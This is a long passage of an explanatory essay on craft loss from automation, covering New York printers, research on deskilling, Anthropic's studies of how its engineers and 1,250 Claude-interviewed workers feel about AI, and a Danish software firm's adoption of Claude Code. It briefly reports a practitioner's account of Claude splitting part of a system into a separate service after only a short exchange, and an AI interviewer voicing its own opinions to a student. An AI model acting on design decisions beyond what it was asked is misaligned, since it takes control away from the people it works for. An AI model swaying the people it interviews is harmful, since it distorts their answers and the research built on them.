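Most of the others left gradually. *The Decline of the Printers Union* (2020) reports that the Times had 1,200 union printers in 1960 and barely 300 by the late 1980s. Its publisher, Bolshevik Tendency, is a far-left group hostile to the deal, but the direction of the change is not in dispute. Since the paper could not lay off anyone the guarantee covered, those printers retired, died or chose to leave. Some went happily, and a reader who commented on Open Culture's article recalls a "cosy retirement" for many operators. According to the CWA,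 the printers' later union, a Detroit contract that followed a strike in the 1990s offered about 90 printers with lifetime guarantees a lump sum of $70,000 if they chose to retire early. That was probably a good offer for anyone who was only waiting for a pension.

The guarantee spared the New York printers from losing their jobs along with their craft, as some printers without one did. Another reader told Open Culture about her father, a Linotype operator at a small Ohio newspaper that brought in computers when he was 59. He tried hard to learn the new keyboard, but his habit of getting everything right, a virtue in his old craft, slowed him down, and he could not reach the typing speed he needed to keep his job. By 60 he was out of work, too young for a state pension, and angry with his union, the owners and himself.

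Big Six protected its current members by giving up jobs for future ones, most of whom had no part in the negotiations. Sherman notes that, with no new hiring, the union could not bring younger printers into the newspapers. Young Americans in occupations exposed to AI now face a milder version of this problem, but in New York the union and the publishers wrote it into a contract.

People who arrived after the change could still become attached to the new work. Peter Rukavina learned computer typesetting and paste-up at a Canadian newspaper in the early 1990s. In ruk.ca's *Farewell etaoin shrdlu*, he writes that when fully digital page layout replaced paste-up a few months after he left, he felt much as the old printers in the film did. He missed the talk between printer and editor as they made a page fit together before the deadline, although the Times's veterans had regarded paste-up as the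 remains of a trade. He is one person, but his case suggests that people might also become attached to supervisory work if they never did the work it replaced.

### Older research on machines and skilled work

The printers were a late example of a pattern that researchers had studied in other trades. In 1951 Eric Trist and Ken Bamforth, a psychologist and a former miner, described what happened when British coal mines brought in conveyors. Small groups of men who had chosen one another used to do the whole job of getting coal. Managers now split the job between shifts and gave each man a single task. The miners became isolated, missed more shifts and held back their effort. Trist and his colleagues later found pits where teams used the same machinery but shared all the tasks, and these teams produced more and missed less work, so managers had chosen to divide the work when the machinery did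 not require it.

Harry Braverman, who had trained as a coppersmith, argued in *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974) that managers separate the planning of work from the doing of it because workers who understand only a fragment are cheaper and easier to control. He called the result deskilling, and Hochwald describes the printers as a classic case. Braverman's argument takes little account of what workers can win by bargaining, and it explains the printers' loss of skill better than their idleness.

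Shoshana Zuboff's *In the Age of the Smart Machine* (1988) describes more mixed effects at pulp and paper mills, where operators who had judged the pulp by touch and smell moved into control rooms and read numbers from screens. Many felt cut off from what they knew. But the screens also showed how the whole plant behaved, and workers could develop a new kind of skill if managers let them use that information.

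Other studies from the 1980s also put much of the responsibility on managers. Preece (1987), in *New Technology and Job Design*, concluded that the managers of one printing company had introduced new technology unimaginatively, at a time when other writers were stressing its flexibility. *The Effects of Programmable Automation on the Work Environment*, part of a 1984 US government report on factories, found that automation generally improved working conditions but could also create stressful or monotonous jobs, depending on the design and managers' goals for it.

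### How far the printers' case applies to AI

The printers shared one craft and bargained through one union with a few newspapers in one city. Programmers work for thousands of firms that compete across borders, and few belong to a union that could stop production. The printers also had time, since fourteen years passed between the Times's first target date for computers and the night it switched, the last four of them after the guarantee. AI agents took over much of the work of writing code far more quickly.

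Ilse's daily work also differs from the printers'. Hochwald found that the computer at the Times left them with too little to do, whereas Ilse has more to read than before, and the shops still depend on her. She is more like the printers in that a new machine made years of her practice unnecessary. But typesetting computers did not write the news, while an AI agent decides how to solve the problem and leaves Ilse to find out whether it decided well.

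Her firm could still copy the 1974 bargain and promise its programmers employment for life, but the printers' experience suggests that the programmers should ask for something more specific. The printers' contract kept them in the composing room but left the publishers free to automate all their work there. Once the printers had given up the right to strike, they had little to bargain with when the publishers brought in the next machine.

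## Anthropic's interviews with its engineers and with 1,250 other workers

Engineers at Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude, are building the system that now does much of their work, whereas New York's newspaper printers lost their craft to computers their employers bought. In December 2025 Anthropic published two studies of how people feel about working with AI. One covers its own engineers and researchers, and for the other Claude interviewed 1,250 people who work elsewhere.

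### Engineers and their employer's product

In August 2025, Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers for *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025). Sixty-eight answered a notice on internal message channels. The other 64 were among 207 people, from 20 teams across the company, whom Anthropic messaged directly. Anthropic interviewed the first 53 people to respond. It also analysed 200,000 transcripts of staff sessions with Claude Code, its coding agent, from February and August 2025.

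The respondents estimated that they used Claude in 59% of their work, up from 28% a year earlier, and that it made them 50% more productive, up from 20%. These estimates may be inaccurate, because respondents had to recall the earlier figures and choose from broad ranges. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, had also found that experienced developers overestimated how much AI sped them up on code they knew well. Other records also suggest that use and productivity increased. The number of code changes completed per engineer per day rose 67% after the company adopted Claude Code. In the transcripts, the agent's longest run of actions without human input rose from about 10 to about 21 in six months.

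More than half of the respondents said they could fully hand over at most a fifth of their work to Claude. They gave it tasks that were dull, low-stakes or easy to check, and kept most of the design work for themselves. One said that the more a task excited them, the less likely they were to use Claude. So in August 2025 an engineer who loved coding could still keep some of the best parts, as the open-source maintainer does.

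Respondents also used Claude for work they would have enjoyed doing themselves. On average, they said they would not have enjoyed 44% of the work they did with Claude. The question offered only two options, so they would have enjoyed the other 56%. Since they used Claude in 59% of their work, the tasks they would have enjoyed but did with Claude made up roughly a third of everything they did. This share does not measure craft loss, because some of them may have enjoyed the same tasks just as much with Claude.

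Only one of the 24 questions in Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey* mentions enjoyment, and none asks whether people like their work more or less than before. The interviews are therefore the main evidence on how people feel about their craft. Anthropic quotes the interviews but does not report how many people held each view.

### What the engineers said about coding

One engineer had expected to feel scared or bored by this point but was excited instead. They used to think they enjoyed writing code, but found that "I actually just enjoy what I get out of writing code". They seem to have been wrong about which of Orchard's two groups they belonged to. Another engineer was glad to have learned to build basic data structures by hand, but had no emotional attachment to doing it and cared more about what the code made possible.

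Others missed the process. An engineer who had programmed for 25 years called the change "the end of an era" and said that feeling competent at coding was central to their satisfaction at work. Another said that "spending your day prompting Claude is not very fun or fulfilling" and preferred to put on some music and build something without it. A third missed the "zen flow state" of refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does) but would gladly give that up to be so much more productive. This engineer thought the gain was worth the craft loss, unlike Dana, the programmer whose raise did not make up for losing her coding.

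Several people feared their skills would atrophy, and one explained how that might happen. Engineers who track down a difficult fault by hand read a lot of code and documentation that the repair doesn't require, and so learn how the whole system works. When Claude finds the fault for them, they learn less. A colleague used to explore every setting of a new tool and could recall the details in conversation, but now had to ask the AI.

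People need coding skill to check Claude's work, but relying on Claude may weaken that skill. Anthropic calls this the "paradox of supervision". One engineer worried much more about this than about losing the skill for its own sake. Someone could worry about supervising badly without missing coding at all.

Not everyone was troubled. One engineer agreed that their skills were fading but said "I just don't need them anymore", while another sometimes solved a problem without Claude to stay sharp. A senior engineer knew what a good answer looked like from years of doing the work by hand, and would have worried more early in their career. A later experiment by Anthropic supports that concern. In it, 52 mostly junior engineers wrote two features with a programming library new to them, then took a quiz. Those who worked with an AI assistant scored 50% on average, and those who worked by hand scored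 67%. The experiment tested learning, so it does not show that experienced engineers lose what they already know.

Work with colleagues also changed for some people. One person asked Claude 80% to 90% of their questions. A senior engineer found it sad that junior staff came to them less often, but admitted that the juniors got better answers and learned faster. About half of those interviewed said collaboration in their teams had not changed.

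Many of Anthropic's engineers could not say what their careers would look like in a few years. One was optimistic in the short term but expected AI eventually to do everything and make them irrelevant. Another felt they came to work each day "to put myself out of a job". Some engineers thus feared job loss even though they were well placed in a growing company. They could worry about losing their jobs and their craft at the same time, and a guarantee of employment would address only the first worry.

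### Answers with a name on them

The first item on the questionnaire is the respondent's name. Unlike the printers Hochwald interviewed, Anthropic's engineers knew that their employer was asking the questions, and they were judging its main product. The company acknowledges that the engineers may have exaggerated the benefits.

Anthropic was interviewing its own employees about its own product, so their criticism deserves more trust than their praise. Some complaints still flatter the product, since an engineer who fears being replaced by Claude is implying that Claude is very good. One engineer said that using Claude all day isn't fun, which is harder to tell an employer. That remark is probably the most revealing in the study, although it is only one remark from a self-selected sample.

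These reactions also date from a much earlier stage of the technology. In August 2025, Anthropic's best models were Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4. By January 2026, according to Fortune (2026), Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, said AI generated "pretty much 100%" of the company's code, and he no longer made even small edits by hand. Infobae reported in October 2026, citing the company's securities filing, that Claude wrote over 90% of Anthropic's code contributions in September.

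The share of code that Claude writes is a different measure from the 59% of work in which engineers used it, but an engineer who kept the exciting tasks in 2025 must have far fewer to keep now. The engineer who gladly gave up the flow state gave up only part of it then, and may or may not feel the same about losing nearly all of it. The people who minded most may have adapted or left.

### How Claude ran the interviews

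The second study, *Introducing Anthropic Interviewer* (Anthropic, 2025), covered 1,250 workers, far more than the first. Anthropic recruited them through crowdworker platforms, which pay people for small online tasks, and accepted only people whose main job was something else. The company recruited 1,000 from any occupation, and the largest groups worked in education, computing and the arts. Another 125 were creative workers, nearly half of them writers, and 125 were scientists from more than 50 fields.

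Researchers gave Claude written instructions covering the study's aim, their hypotheses about each group and advice on good interviewing. Claude drafted the questions and the order of the conversation, and the researchers edited the draft. Claude then interviewed each participant by text for 10 to 15 minutes, following the plan but adapting its questions to the answers. A researcher analysed the transcripts with Claude, and a separate AI tool sorted the answers into themes and counted how many people raised each one. Participants also filled in a short survey, so some percentages in the results come from survey answers and others from an AI's count of what people mentioned in the interviews.

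The sample leaves out some of the people AI has hurt most. A translator who had lost her job to AI and not found another would not have qualified. One creative director in the study said that a photographer they used to pay $2,000 a day no longer got the work. The study includes the director, as someone AI helps, but not the photographer.

### Workers in general

Among the 1,000 general workers, 86% said that AI saved them time and 65% were satisfied with its role in their work. The second figure doesn't measure satisfaction with the job itself, since a worker might well approve of an AI agent that gets more payments through and still dread going to work.

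In the interviews, 55% expressed anxiety about what AI would do to their future, while 41% felt secure and thought human skills were irreplaceable. A quarter of the anxious group limited their use of AI. One educator, for example, always wrote their own lesson plans. Another quarter took on extra duties or more specialised tasks. An interpreter who expected AI to replace most interpreters was preparing to change trades. Anthropic counted people who feared for their income together with any who feared losing the work itself, so the 55% figure does not measure how common either fear was.

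Another figure relates more closely to craft loss. In the interviews, 48% of the workers had considered moving towards jobs managing AI systems instead of doing the technical work. A communications professional expected to end up prompting, training and checking the models "rather than actually doing the work myself". Anthropic presents this as a career plan, and Pavel would welcome it. It is unclear whether most of the 48% wanted such a job or only expected to have one.

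Workers generally wanted to keep the tasks central to their professional identity and give AI the routine ones. A pastor hoped AI would take over administration and free up time to be with people, but did not want to become so dependent on it that they could not do what they were "called to do". This division is harder for programmers, because writing code was both the routine part of the job and the part that many of them loved.

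Many people also kept their use of AI quiet, and 69% mentioned the stigma attached to it. A fact-checker who heard a colleague say that they hated AI said nothing and told nobody how they worked, fearing that colleagues would think less of them for using the tool at all. Frade describes a different loss of standing, in which other people can no longer easily see a senior developer's skill.

### Creative workers and scientists

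Creative workers reported the largest gains, with 97% saying that AI saved them time and 68% saying that it improved the quality of their work. One photographer's turnaround fell from 12 weeks to about three, which left time for careful edits that might otherwise have been skipped and so may have added some craft to the work. But 70% of the group mentioned trying to manage what their peers thought about AI, and fear for their livelihoods came up throughout the interviews. One artist expected to have to sell AI-generated pictures to keep earning a living.

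Anthropic also rated how strongly the interviews expressed various emotions. The Decoder's *70% of creative professionals fear stigma over AI use, Anthropic study finds* reports that creative workers scored around 60 for satisfaction and only around 20 for pride. Pride could be low because AI reduces people's sense of authorship. It could equally be low because the interviewer asked about AI, and few people are proud of a tool, whatever they feel about their finished work. Without a score from before they used AI, nobody can tell which explanation is right.

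All 125 creative professionals said they wanted to stay in control of what they made, but several admitted that they had not. One artist described their work as 60% AI and 40% their own ideas, and a musician said they hated to admit that a piece of software had most of the control.

The scientists were more willing to give up the core of their work, at least in principle. They used AI mainly for reviewing literature, writing and coding. They kept hypotheses and experiments for themselves, largely because they did not trust AI with them. Trust and reliability were the main obstacle in 79% of the interviews, and one mathematician said checking the output took as much time as AI had saved. Yet 91% wanted more help from AI, and many hoped it would suggest new scientific ideas. Fewer than one in ten mentioned skill atrophy.

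Scientists generally did not fear for their jobs. A microbiologist said that working with one bacterial strain required someone to act when the cells reached particular colours, and that nobody had fully written this down. But these scientists were imagining a helpful partner, and they answered before AI began to solve famous open problems in mathematics. Someone who wants an AI to contribute ideas may feel differently if all the best ideas come from the AI.

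### What people say they do and what the logs show

Anthropic distinguishes augmentation, in which the AI works on a task together with a person, from automation, in which the AI does the task directly. In the interviews, 65% of participants described their use as mainly augmentation and 35% as mainly automation. In its analysis of actual conversations with Claude, 47% of tasks were augmentation and 49% were automation, with the rest unclassified.

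Anthropic lists several possible explanations for the difference between the two datasets. Workers may think they are more involved than they are. The datasets also covered different people, some participants used other companies' AI, and a person may rewrite Claude's draft after the conversation ends, which the logs would not record.

The two percentages also differ because the first is a share of people and the second is a share of tasks. Suppose 100 workers each give Claude ten tasks a week, collaborating with it on six and leaving it to do the other four. All 100 would correctly say that they mainly collaborate, but the logs would show only 60% collaboration. Heavy users widen the difference, since someone who hands over 200 tasks a week counts 200 times in the logs but once in the interviews. So the gap doesn't have to mean that anyone is wrong about their own work.

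In *Who's driving?*, Vintar, Brglez and colleagues (2026) looked for self-deception more directly, using the public transcripts of the interviews with creative workers. Nine experienced creative professionals read 120 of the interviews without the part in which the workers said who was in charge. Judging only from the descriptions of the work, they attributed an average of 32% of the ideas and 24% of the authorship to AI. A quarter of the interviews received an authorship score of 40% or more, although the workers usually said that they were in control.

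The researchers call this weak support for their suspicion, and they are right to be cautious. A single judge rated each creative field, and the design judge always gave AI zero authorship because the law does not recognise it as an author. One photographer claimed to make most of the decisions, but AI was scored at 90% on both measures. The project they described was adding trim and an embroidered heart to a picture of a dress at a client's request, so most of the idea came from the client, whom the ratings leave out.

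A better test would compare what each person says with what that person does. Anthropic's terms for interviews completed after 23 March 2026 allow it to combine a participant's answers with summaries of their Claude use. That would avoid comparing different people, though participants who know about it may speak less freely.

### What an AI interviewer can find out

An AI can interview more people than a research team could afford to, and some people tell it things they hide at work. Van Nuenen, Sachdeva and Chopra (2026), in *The Fabricated Front*, reanalysed all 1,250 transcripts and found many such admissions. One software developer said their team's developers shared AI tools with one another and hid them completely from management. They had finished a job in 16 minutes and kept the rest of the day for a long weekend. Claude, the interviewer, would not report them to management, although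 participants knew that Anthropic would publish the transcripts.

Other experiments suggest what people may leave out of interviews. *Can AI interview?* (Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 41 students to a text interview with either an AI or a trained but inexpert person. The AI asked 31 questions on average, compared with 14 for the human interviewers, and drew out 65% more text. The researchers could not detect a difference in how specific the answers were, but the groups were too small to rule out a moderate one. Five of the 20 students interviewed by the AI skipped questions, while none of those interviewed by a person did.

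In *When the Interviewer Is a Bot* (Zhang, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a voice system interviewed 15 students about AI. Five felt more comfortable than they would have with a person, and one felt no need to answer in depth. Only about 5% of the system's turns asked for more detail or an example. It sometimes voiced opinions, telling one student that AI could speed up learning. Both experiments used different systems from Anthropic's, so they show problems that can occur in AI interviews but not whether they occurred in Anthropic's.

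A lack of detail in people's answers is a bigger problem for studying craft loss than for studying time saved. People know whether a task took less time, but they may not realise what they miss about their work until an interviewer asks them to describe a good day in detail and then waits. Cotter, De and Kumar (2026), in *Qualitative Researchers Point Out The Limitations of AI's Contributions*, argue that a human interviewer can notice tone, draw on shared experience and change direction, while an AI only carries out its instructions. Claude did adapt its questions, so this is too strong as a claim about what AI could ever do. But Anthropic says that a text interview may miss emotional cues, and a 10-minute chat leaves little time for a story like Frade's three days on one bug.

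A further problem is that participants were telling an AI what they thought of AI. *MimiTalk* (2025) compared interviews by AI and by people, and found that those who spoke to the AI expressed more trust in AI and gave more uniform answers, though they were also franker about matters such as academic misconduct. An interview can also change people's opinions. Ohio State University's *AI Interviews Deepen Survey Responses But May Also Shape Opinions* (2025) describes an experiment in which 2,243 American adults were asked about immigration and tariffs, some of them by a chatbot. Those who spoke to the chatbot gave more reasons, and their views afterwards were slightly more polarised. Researchers should expect some effect of this kind when they measure a feeling that people have barely put into words.

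### Questions chosen by the company

Anthropic instructed Claude to find out how people fit AI into their work and, for creative workers and scientists, what they wanted or trusted it to do. The instructions did not include asking whether people missed what AI had taken over, so a worker who did would have had to bring it up.

The questions also shaped the most striking percentages. Vintar and colleagues report that the interviews with creative workers regularly included a question about who or what was driving the creative decisions, so it is less surprising that all 125 said they wanted control. The general workers may have been asked similar questions. *AgentDoxx* (2026) includes questions modelled on their interviews, one about the influence of colleagues and another about maintaining skills where AI "could potentially take over". If Claude asked those questions, some of the 69% who mentioned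 stigma and the 55% who expressed anxiety were responding to a subject the interviewer had raised.

Nearly 98% of participants rated their satisfaction at 5 or more out of 7, and 97% felt that the conversation had captured their thoughts well. These ratings make it unlikely that the interviews went badly wrong, but participants could not easily judge whether the interviews had missed important questions. *AI-Conducted Interviews in Empirical Software Engineering* (2026) covers a similar trial and draws no conclusion about accuracy or completeness, because the trial had no human interviewers for comparison.

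Independent interviews inside a company, such as those at a Danish software firm, avoid the problem of a vendor asking about its own product, but they reach far fewer people and still require the employer's permission.

### What outsiders can check

Anthropic published the questionnaire for its own staff but not their answers, so outsiders have to rely on the quotations it chose. It released all 1,250 transcripts from the second study, which let other researchers read whole conversations and disagree with its account.

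Van Nuenen and colleagues used these interviews to study what workers protect. They had an AI model label each transcript, and two people who independently labelled 50 of them agreed with the model in roughly 85% of judgements. Workers often resisted letting AI hide their own voice or leave them unable to answer for the content, resisting in 344 cases and letting it happen in 464. They rarely resisted when AI hid how much effort, attention or uncertainty had gone into the work, doing so in 50 cases and letting it happen in 822. The workers seem to have cared more about being recognisably the author than about others seeing their labour. They may still have cared about doing the labour, because someone can miss an activity without caring whether a manager knows they did it.

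One of their cases involves craft more directly. A nursery teacher gave an AI examples of their own observations of children and had it write new ones for parents in the same style. The teacher still appeared to be the author, but now worried that if they went back to writing the observations themselves, somebody would notice the drop in quality.

The transcripts would also show how many of the 1,250 described missing the work itself, but neither group of outside researchers counted them. The count would be a minimum, since Claude did not ask about this. Nobody can ask the participants follow-up questions, because Anthropic removed their names. However, Northeastern University's *Anthropic's 'anonymous' interviews cracked by professor with an LLM* (2026) describes how easily a researcher linked some of the scientists' interviews to published papers.

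The usage logs are harder to check. In spring 2026 Anthropic let three outside institutions design their own studies of how people use Claude. In that pilot, Anthropic decided which data to share and reviewed the write-ups for accuracy about its methods, while the researchers kept control of their conclusions. Outsiders can test much of what Anthropic wrote about what the 1,250 workers said, but they still need the company's permission to compare it with what people did.

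## A Danish software company one year after adopting AI

University researchers have asked some of the questions that Anthropic left out. For *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering*, published in September 2026, Adam Alami, Elda Paja and Abhishek Tiwari interviewed 21 people at a large Danish software company about a year after it began urging staff to use AI.

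SoftHouse is a pseudonym for a company with 1,200 employees, half of them software engineers, and customers in more than 50 countries. Its software is used in some public health, government and tax services, where a fault can break the law or harm the public, so SoftHouse expects its staff to take responsibility for whatever they deliver.

### The five-level scale

SoftHouse started its AI programme in January 2025 with GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant. Three months later, after engineers complained about the quality of its code, the company switched to Claude Code and Claude Desktop. Management asked teams to experiment and share what they learned, but did not order anyone to use the tools. It also gave each project an "AI ambassador", who might have no previous experience with AI.

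The company also had people rate their own use of AI on a scale from 1, for a novice, to 5, for someone whose agents carry out the work. One engineer said that his department wanted everyone at level 4. The head of a business unit reported that some developers had reached level 5, and that one had not written a line of code in the past month. Managers mostly took higher ratings as evidence of success, but a person like Ilse would raise her rating by giving up the part of the job she enjoyed.

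After a year, SoftHouse had not reached its goal of having half its engineers adopt AI, which was one reason it joined the research project.

### Who took part and what the researchers asked

Alami and his colleagues first held five meetings with senior managers to learn how the programme had developed. They then interviewed ten software engineers, three architects (who decide how the parts of a system fit together), three testers and five senior managers, one of whom directed the AI programme. The interviews lasted about 50 minutes on average. Half of the participants had worked in the industry for 20 years or more, and at least 19 of the 21 had ten years' experience or more, so nearly all of them had learned their trade long before AI could do it.

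The interviewer asked people how they felt about the change to their work and role, how they experienced being responsible for code they had not written, and whether they did anything to keep up their skills. When someone raised a concern, the interviewer might ask whether it was about the quality of their work, their reputation or their job. The answers can separate fear of job loss from other worries, which Anthropic's count of anxious workers could not do. But the researchers were studying "psychological costs", which they define as adverse experiences, and did not count benefits.

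The director of the AI programme recruited the volunteers and knew who they were, which may have made some of them cautious. Even so, a test manager called the rating of people's AI use "very offensive and uncomfortable".

Twelve participants later read a 15-page report of the findings and discussed it in a second interview. They largely agreed with it, and one engineer said colleagues had talked about some of these things over lunch but never confronted them openly. None of the twelve was an architect and only one was a tester, so this check supports the findings about engineers better than those about architects and testers.

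### The five costs

Alami and colleagues sort what people told them into five costs. They trace each cost to a feature of AI and to conditions at SoftHouse that made it worse. They describe these links as patterns in people's accounts and do not claim to have shown cause and effect.

Uncertainty distress begins with the pace of AI. New models arrived before people had settled into working with the old ones, so nobody knew how long anything they learned would stay useful. One architect used some of his free time to keep up. The scale added pressure because staff did not know what would happen to people who stayed near the bottom of it. The test manager connected this with news of layoffs elsewhere and said everybody was probably "motivated to use AI by fear".

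Accountability anxiety comes from having to vouch for work without fully understanding it. One senior engineer had to make a phone app receive notifications on both Android and iOS, and had no idea how. Asking Claude for a solution took away his dread of starting, but then he worried whether the solution worked and whether he could stand behind it. SoftHouse's high standards and unfinished rules on AI made such worries worse. Some people avoided AI altogether because they did not know what the rules allowed.

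This anxiety increases cognitive load, because people who must answer for code they did not write have to read it closely. One engineer who checked such code line by line said he had to work harder with AI than without it, partly because being able to do more made him feel that he should. Vella and Blincoe's *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026) also found that engineers' effort shifted modestly towards checking over time.

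The researchers trace the remaining two effects, disrupted craft identity and eroded meaning and satisfaction, to AI taking over the activities at the centre of a person's work. Disrupted craft identity means that people struggle to remain the kind of professional they had become when their work no longer calls for one. The researchers' main example is an engineer who went from writing code to prompting an AI and reading the result. Eroded meaning and satisfaction means that people lose what the work used to give them. Another engineer had been proud of his keyboard shortcuts and his ability to find his way around a large body of code. He had worked hard on both, and now they mattered much less.

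### Which costs are craft loss

The last two downsides are forms of craft loss. One affects professional identity and the other mostly affects satisfaction in the process of working, so a person could experience either alone, but all ten engineers mentioned both.

Fear of job loss appears mainly under uncertainty distress rather than in its own category, alongside worries about keeping up that someone with a secure job could also have. A person can feel accountability anxiety and heavier cognitive load while keeping the job and caring little about who writes the code.

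The table shows how many people in each role mentioned each cost at least once.

| Cost | Kind of loss | Engineers (10) | Architects (3) | Testers (3) | Senior managers (5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty distress | Partly fear of job loss | 10 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Accountability anxiety | Neither | 10 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Heavier cognitive load | Neither | 7 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Disrupted craft identity | Craft loss | 10 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
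| Eroded meaning and satisfaction | Craft loss | 10 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

These counts do not measure how strongly anyone felt. Someone who mourned for most of an hour counts the same as someone who mentioned one regret. Pavel, who enjoys working with the agent, would count as a case of eroded satisfaction if he said he missed his keyboard shortcuts. One researcher classified the interviews and another reviewed the result, so there is no independent second classification to compare. The paper also attributes the same remark, that the product no longer felt like the speaker's own work, to two different engineers.

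The classification helps show what each remedy could do. A promise of employment would resolve part of the uncertainty. SoftHouse could reduce accountability anxiety by finishing its rules on AI, and cognitive load by allowing time for checking. Alami and colleagues suggest that reassurance about employment may leave disrupted identity unresolved, because people can, like Ilse, have a skill they no longer get to use, but they did not compare people with and without such reassurance. For the craft losses, they propose redesigning jobs so that people keep some of the work they value. Nobody at SoftHouse had yet tried this as a remedy.

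### Engineers, testers and architects

The ten engineers made 47 of a possible 50 mentions in the table, and the other eleven people made 13 of a possible 55. The researchers attribute the difference to "agency displacement", the extent to which AI takes over the activities in which people use their judgement and expertise. AI writes code, which was what made someone an engineer, but it does less of what defines a tester, an architect or a manager.

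One test engineer fits this explanation well. She used AI to find gaps in her tests and liked working with it. Her craft was already checking, so a tool that gave her more to check did not take it away. Dasanayake, Mohanani and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Software Testing*, found similar attitudes among 64 practitioners, who were mostly positive about AI as an assistant whose work people must check. They asked about benefits and risks rather than enjoyment, so their survey offers only modest support.

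The test manager had a different worry, mainly a fear of losing her job because of her role's low standing. She said that "a tester is easier to fire than an architect", and she avoided more advanced uses of AI because she thought a mistake would have worse consequences for her than for others.

Melegati (2026), in *Role and Identity Work of Software Engineering Professionals*, gives reasons to take that standing seriously. He cites a survey of 220 software professionals in four countries, in which the drawbacks mentioned of a testing career included being treated as second-class citizens, having no part in decisions and taking the blame for poor quality. He also argues that AI may turn developers into testers of the code it generates. If so, developers would lose the work they chose and be left with work that many of them look down on. This may be why checking feels like a demotion to an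 engineer but like ordinary work to a tester. Melegati did no interviews for the paper, which is a plan for future research in which he would ask developers and testers for stories of great challenges they had overcome.

Other people at SoftHouse fit the role explanation less well. The test manager feared a future spent "reviewing stuff, which nobody likes", although reviewing is close to what a tester does. A principal architect with 30 years' experience was delighted to have "a developer in my back pocket" who could build his prototypes, but he also said that AI was "taking away all the fun parts", because he loved going back to check his ideas in the code. He still made the big decisions, but he missed work that was not officially the core of his role.

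It therefore seems better to ask which activities a person values than which role they have. Alami and colleagues come close to saying this when they discuss the limits of their explanation. They developed the explanation from the same interviews it explains, so those interviews cannot test it. It also does not obviously account for the engineers' greater uncertainty and accountability anxiety. These may arise more because engineers' AI output went into products that had to work, while most managers used AI to write documents.

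For *AI Where It Matters*, Choudhuri, Badea and colleagues (2025) asked more directly what people value. In July 2025 they had 860 Microsoft developers rate how well each of their tasks fitted their professional identity. Of those who rated coding, 97% agreed that it did, compared with 91% for system design, 59% for testing and 31% for documentation. Developers were slightly less open to AI's help with tasks they identified with, yet they used it slightly more on them, so greater use need not mean that people welcome it. One respondent did not want AI to write code because "That's the part I enjoy and is the core of my work."

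These figures support the idea that AI took over the task most developers identify with, although the survey measured willingness to use AI, not a sense of loss. Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues (2026) also report in *To Copilot and Beyond* that developers spend only about a tenth of their working day writing code, so a study of how people spend their time could make the change look small.

The figure for system design suggests that architects may be next. In July 2026, van Heesch, Zimmermann and Kohls led a conference discussion among 22 practitioners and academics, reported in *What Will Remain Human in Software Architecture?* (2026). The group broadly agreed that decisions about a system's architecture would remain human. But one practitioner said that Claude had gone ahead and split part of a system into a separate service after a short exchange. Another participant kept certain tasks away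 from AI for fear of losing the skill, and said "of course I enjoy doing it myself", while someone else saw no point in doing what a machine could do. At least twelve participants were academics, so the group may not be typical of architects in companies.

### Juniors and seniors

Only one of the ten engineers in the SoftHouse sample was a junior, so it provides little evidence about people at the start of a career. *Generative AI in the Software Engineering Domain* (Schmitt, Gajos and Mokryn, 2024) compared juniors with seniors in eleven interviews at an American software company in the summer of 2023. Several of the six juniors worried that relying on AI would stop them from learning, and one wanted some pride and ownership in work that was not all "spit out of the machine".

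The seniors were less troubled. Most used AI but thought it had little to offer in their own work, and one was not very worried because he did not have it write his functions. Their sense of expertise was safe as long as AI was not good enough to do that work. By 2026 the experienced engineers at SoftHouse could no longer say it wasn't. The two companies differ in too many ways for a strict comparison, but improvements in AI probably explain much of the change. Mali and colleagues also found in 2026 that programmers with at least five years' experience reported larger changes in the experience of programming than newer programmers did.

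### How people coped

The researchers divide people's responses to a downside into managing it, reducing it and putting up with it. People managed downsides mainly by staying in control. They read the AI's plan before letting it proceed, kept complex tasks for themselves, and deliberately slowed down.

Several employees wrote code by hand to keep their skills. The lead engineer who described himself as someone who now prompts an AI started each day this way, because "if you don't use it, you lose it". A colleague set aside time for it, and the junior engineer limited what he gave to AI so that he would not forget how to do the work himself. *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026), based on thirteen interviews with interns and junior developers, found that they also kept practicing without AI. They readily said that their colleagues depended too much on AI but denied that they did so themselves.

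Coding by hand protects against skill atrophy and helps people check what an AI produces. It does less for satisfaction, since the product is no longer made that way. SoftHouse encouraged AI without requiring it, but people at a company that requires it may not be free to start the day coding by hand.

Others redefined their role. One participant spoke of "delivering software, not delivering code", which shifts pride from the process to the outcome, where Pavel already finds it. Some came to see themselves as directing AI or as guarding the design of the whole system. *Developer Productivity in the Age of Generative AI* (Appiah, 2026) reports a similar change among twelve senior engineers, whose move "from coder to conductor" gave them more autonomy, though they feared losing their skills. Alami and colleagues, by contrast, mostly heard about lost autonomy. A redefined role may therefore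 be a real gain for some people, but it is hard to tell from an interview whether someone believes in the new role or is making the best of it.

For some, neither response was enough. An engineer with 30 years in the industry said that losing the enjoyment of coding was "not a nice feeling", and others looked for it outside paid work. When the interviewer asked the lead engineer how he dealt with the extra mental burden, he answered, "I don't. I just keep going." The researchers interviewed people at one point in the programme, so they cannot say whether those who put up with their losses will adapt, burn out or leave.

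### Costs among people who accept AI

Alami and colleagues found little sign that anyone opposed adopting AI. People who used it little mostly blamed clients' restrictions, lack of time or difficulty finding a use for it. People at every level of use reported drawbacks, from an engineer whose clients' rules limited him to weak local models, to the three engineers whose agents carried out several steps of the work.

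The interviews may make acceptance look more common than it was, because the engineers volunteered for them. By its own measure, the company had not persuaded half of its engineers to adopt AI, yet all ten engineers interviewed used it to some extent. Engineers who refused to use AI would have had little reason to volunteer for a study of what using it was like.

*The Psychological Costs of Adopting AI* (Champniss, 2026) gives some reason to doubt that psychological costs and acceptance of AI generally go together. In a survey of more than 1,200 employees in the United States and Britain, those with more "psychological debt", including threats to their identity and sense of competence, used AI less often and for simpler tasks. Such costs may put people off, or people who rarely use AI may feel less at ease with it. The survey covered many kinds of workers, so its average result doesn't rule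 out heavy users who feel the losses keenly. At SoftHouse, the lead engineer who codes by hand every morning was one of the three most advanced AI users interviewed.

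## What programmers wrote and told reporters in 2026

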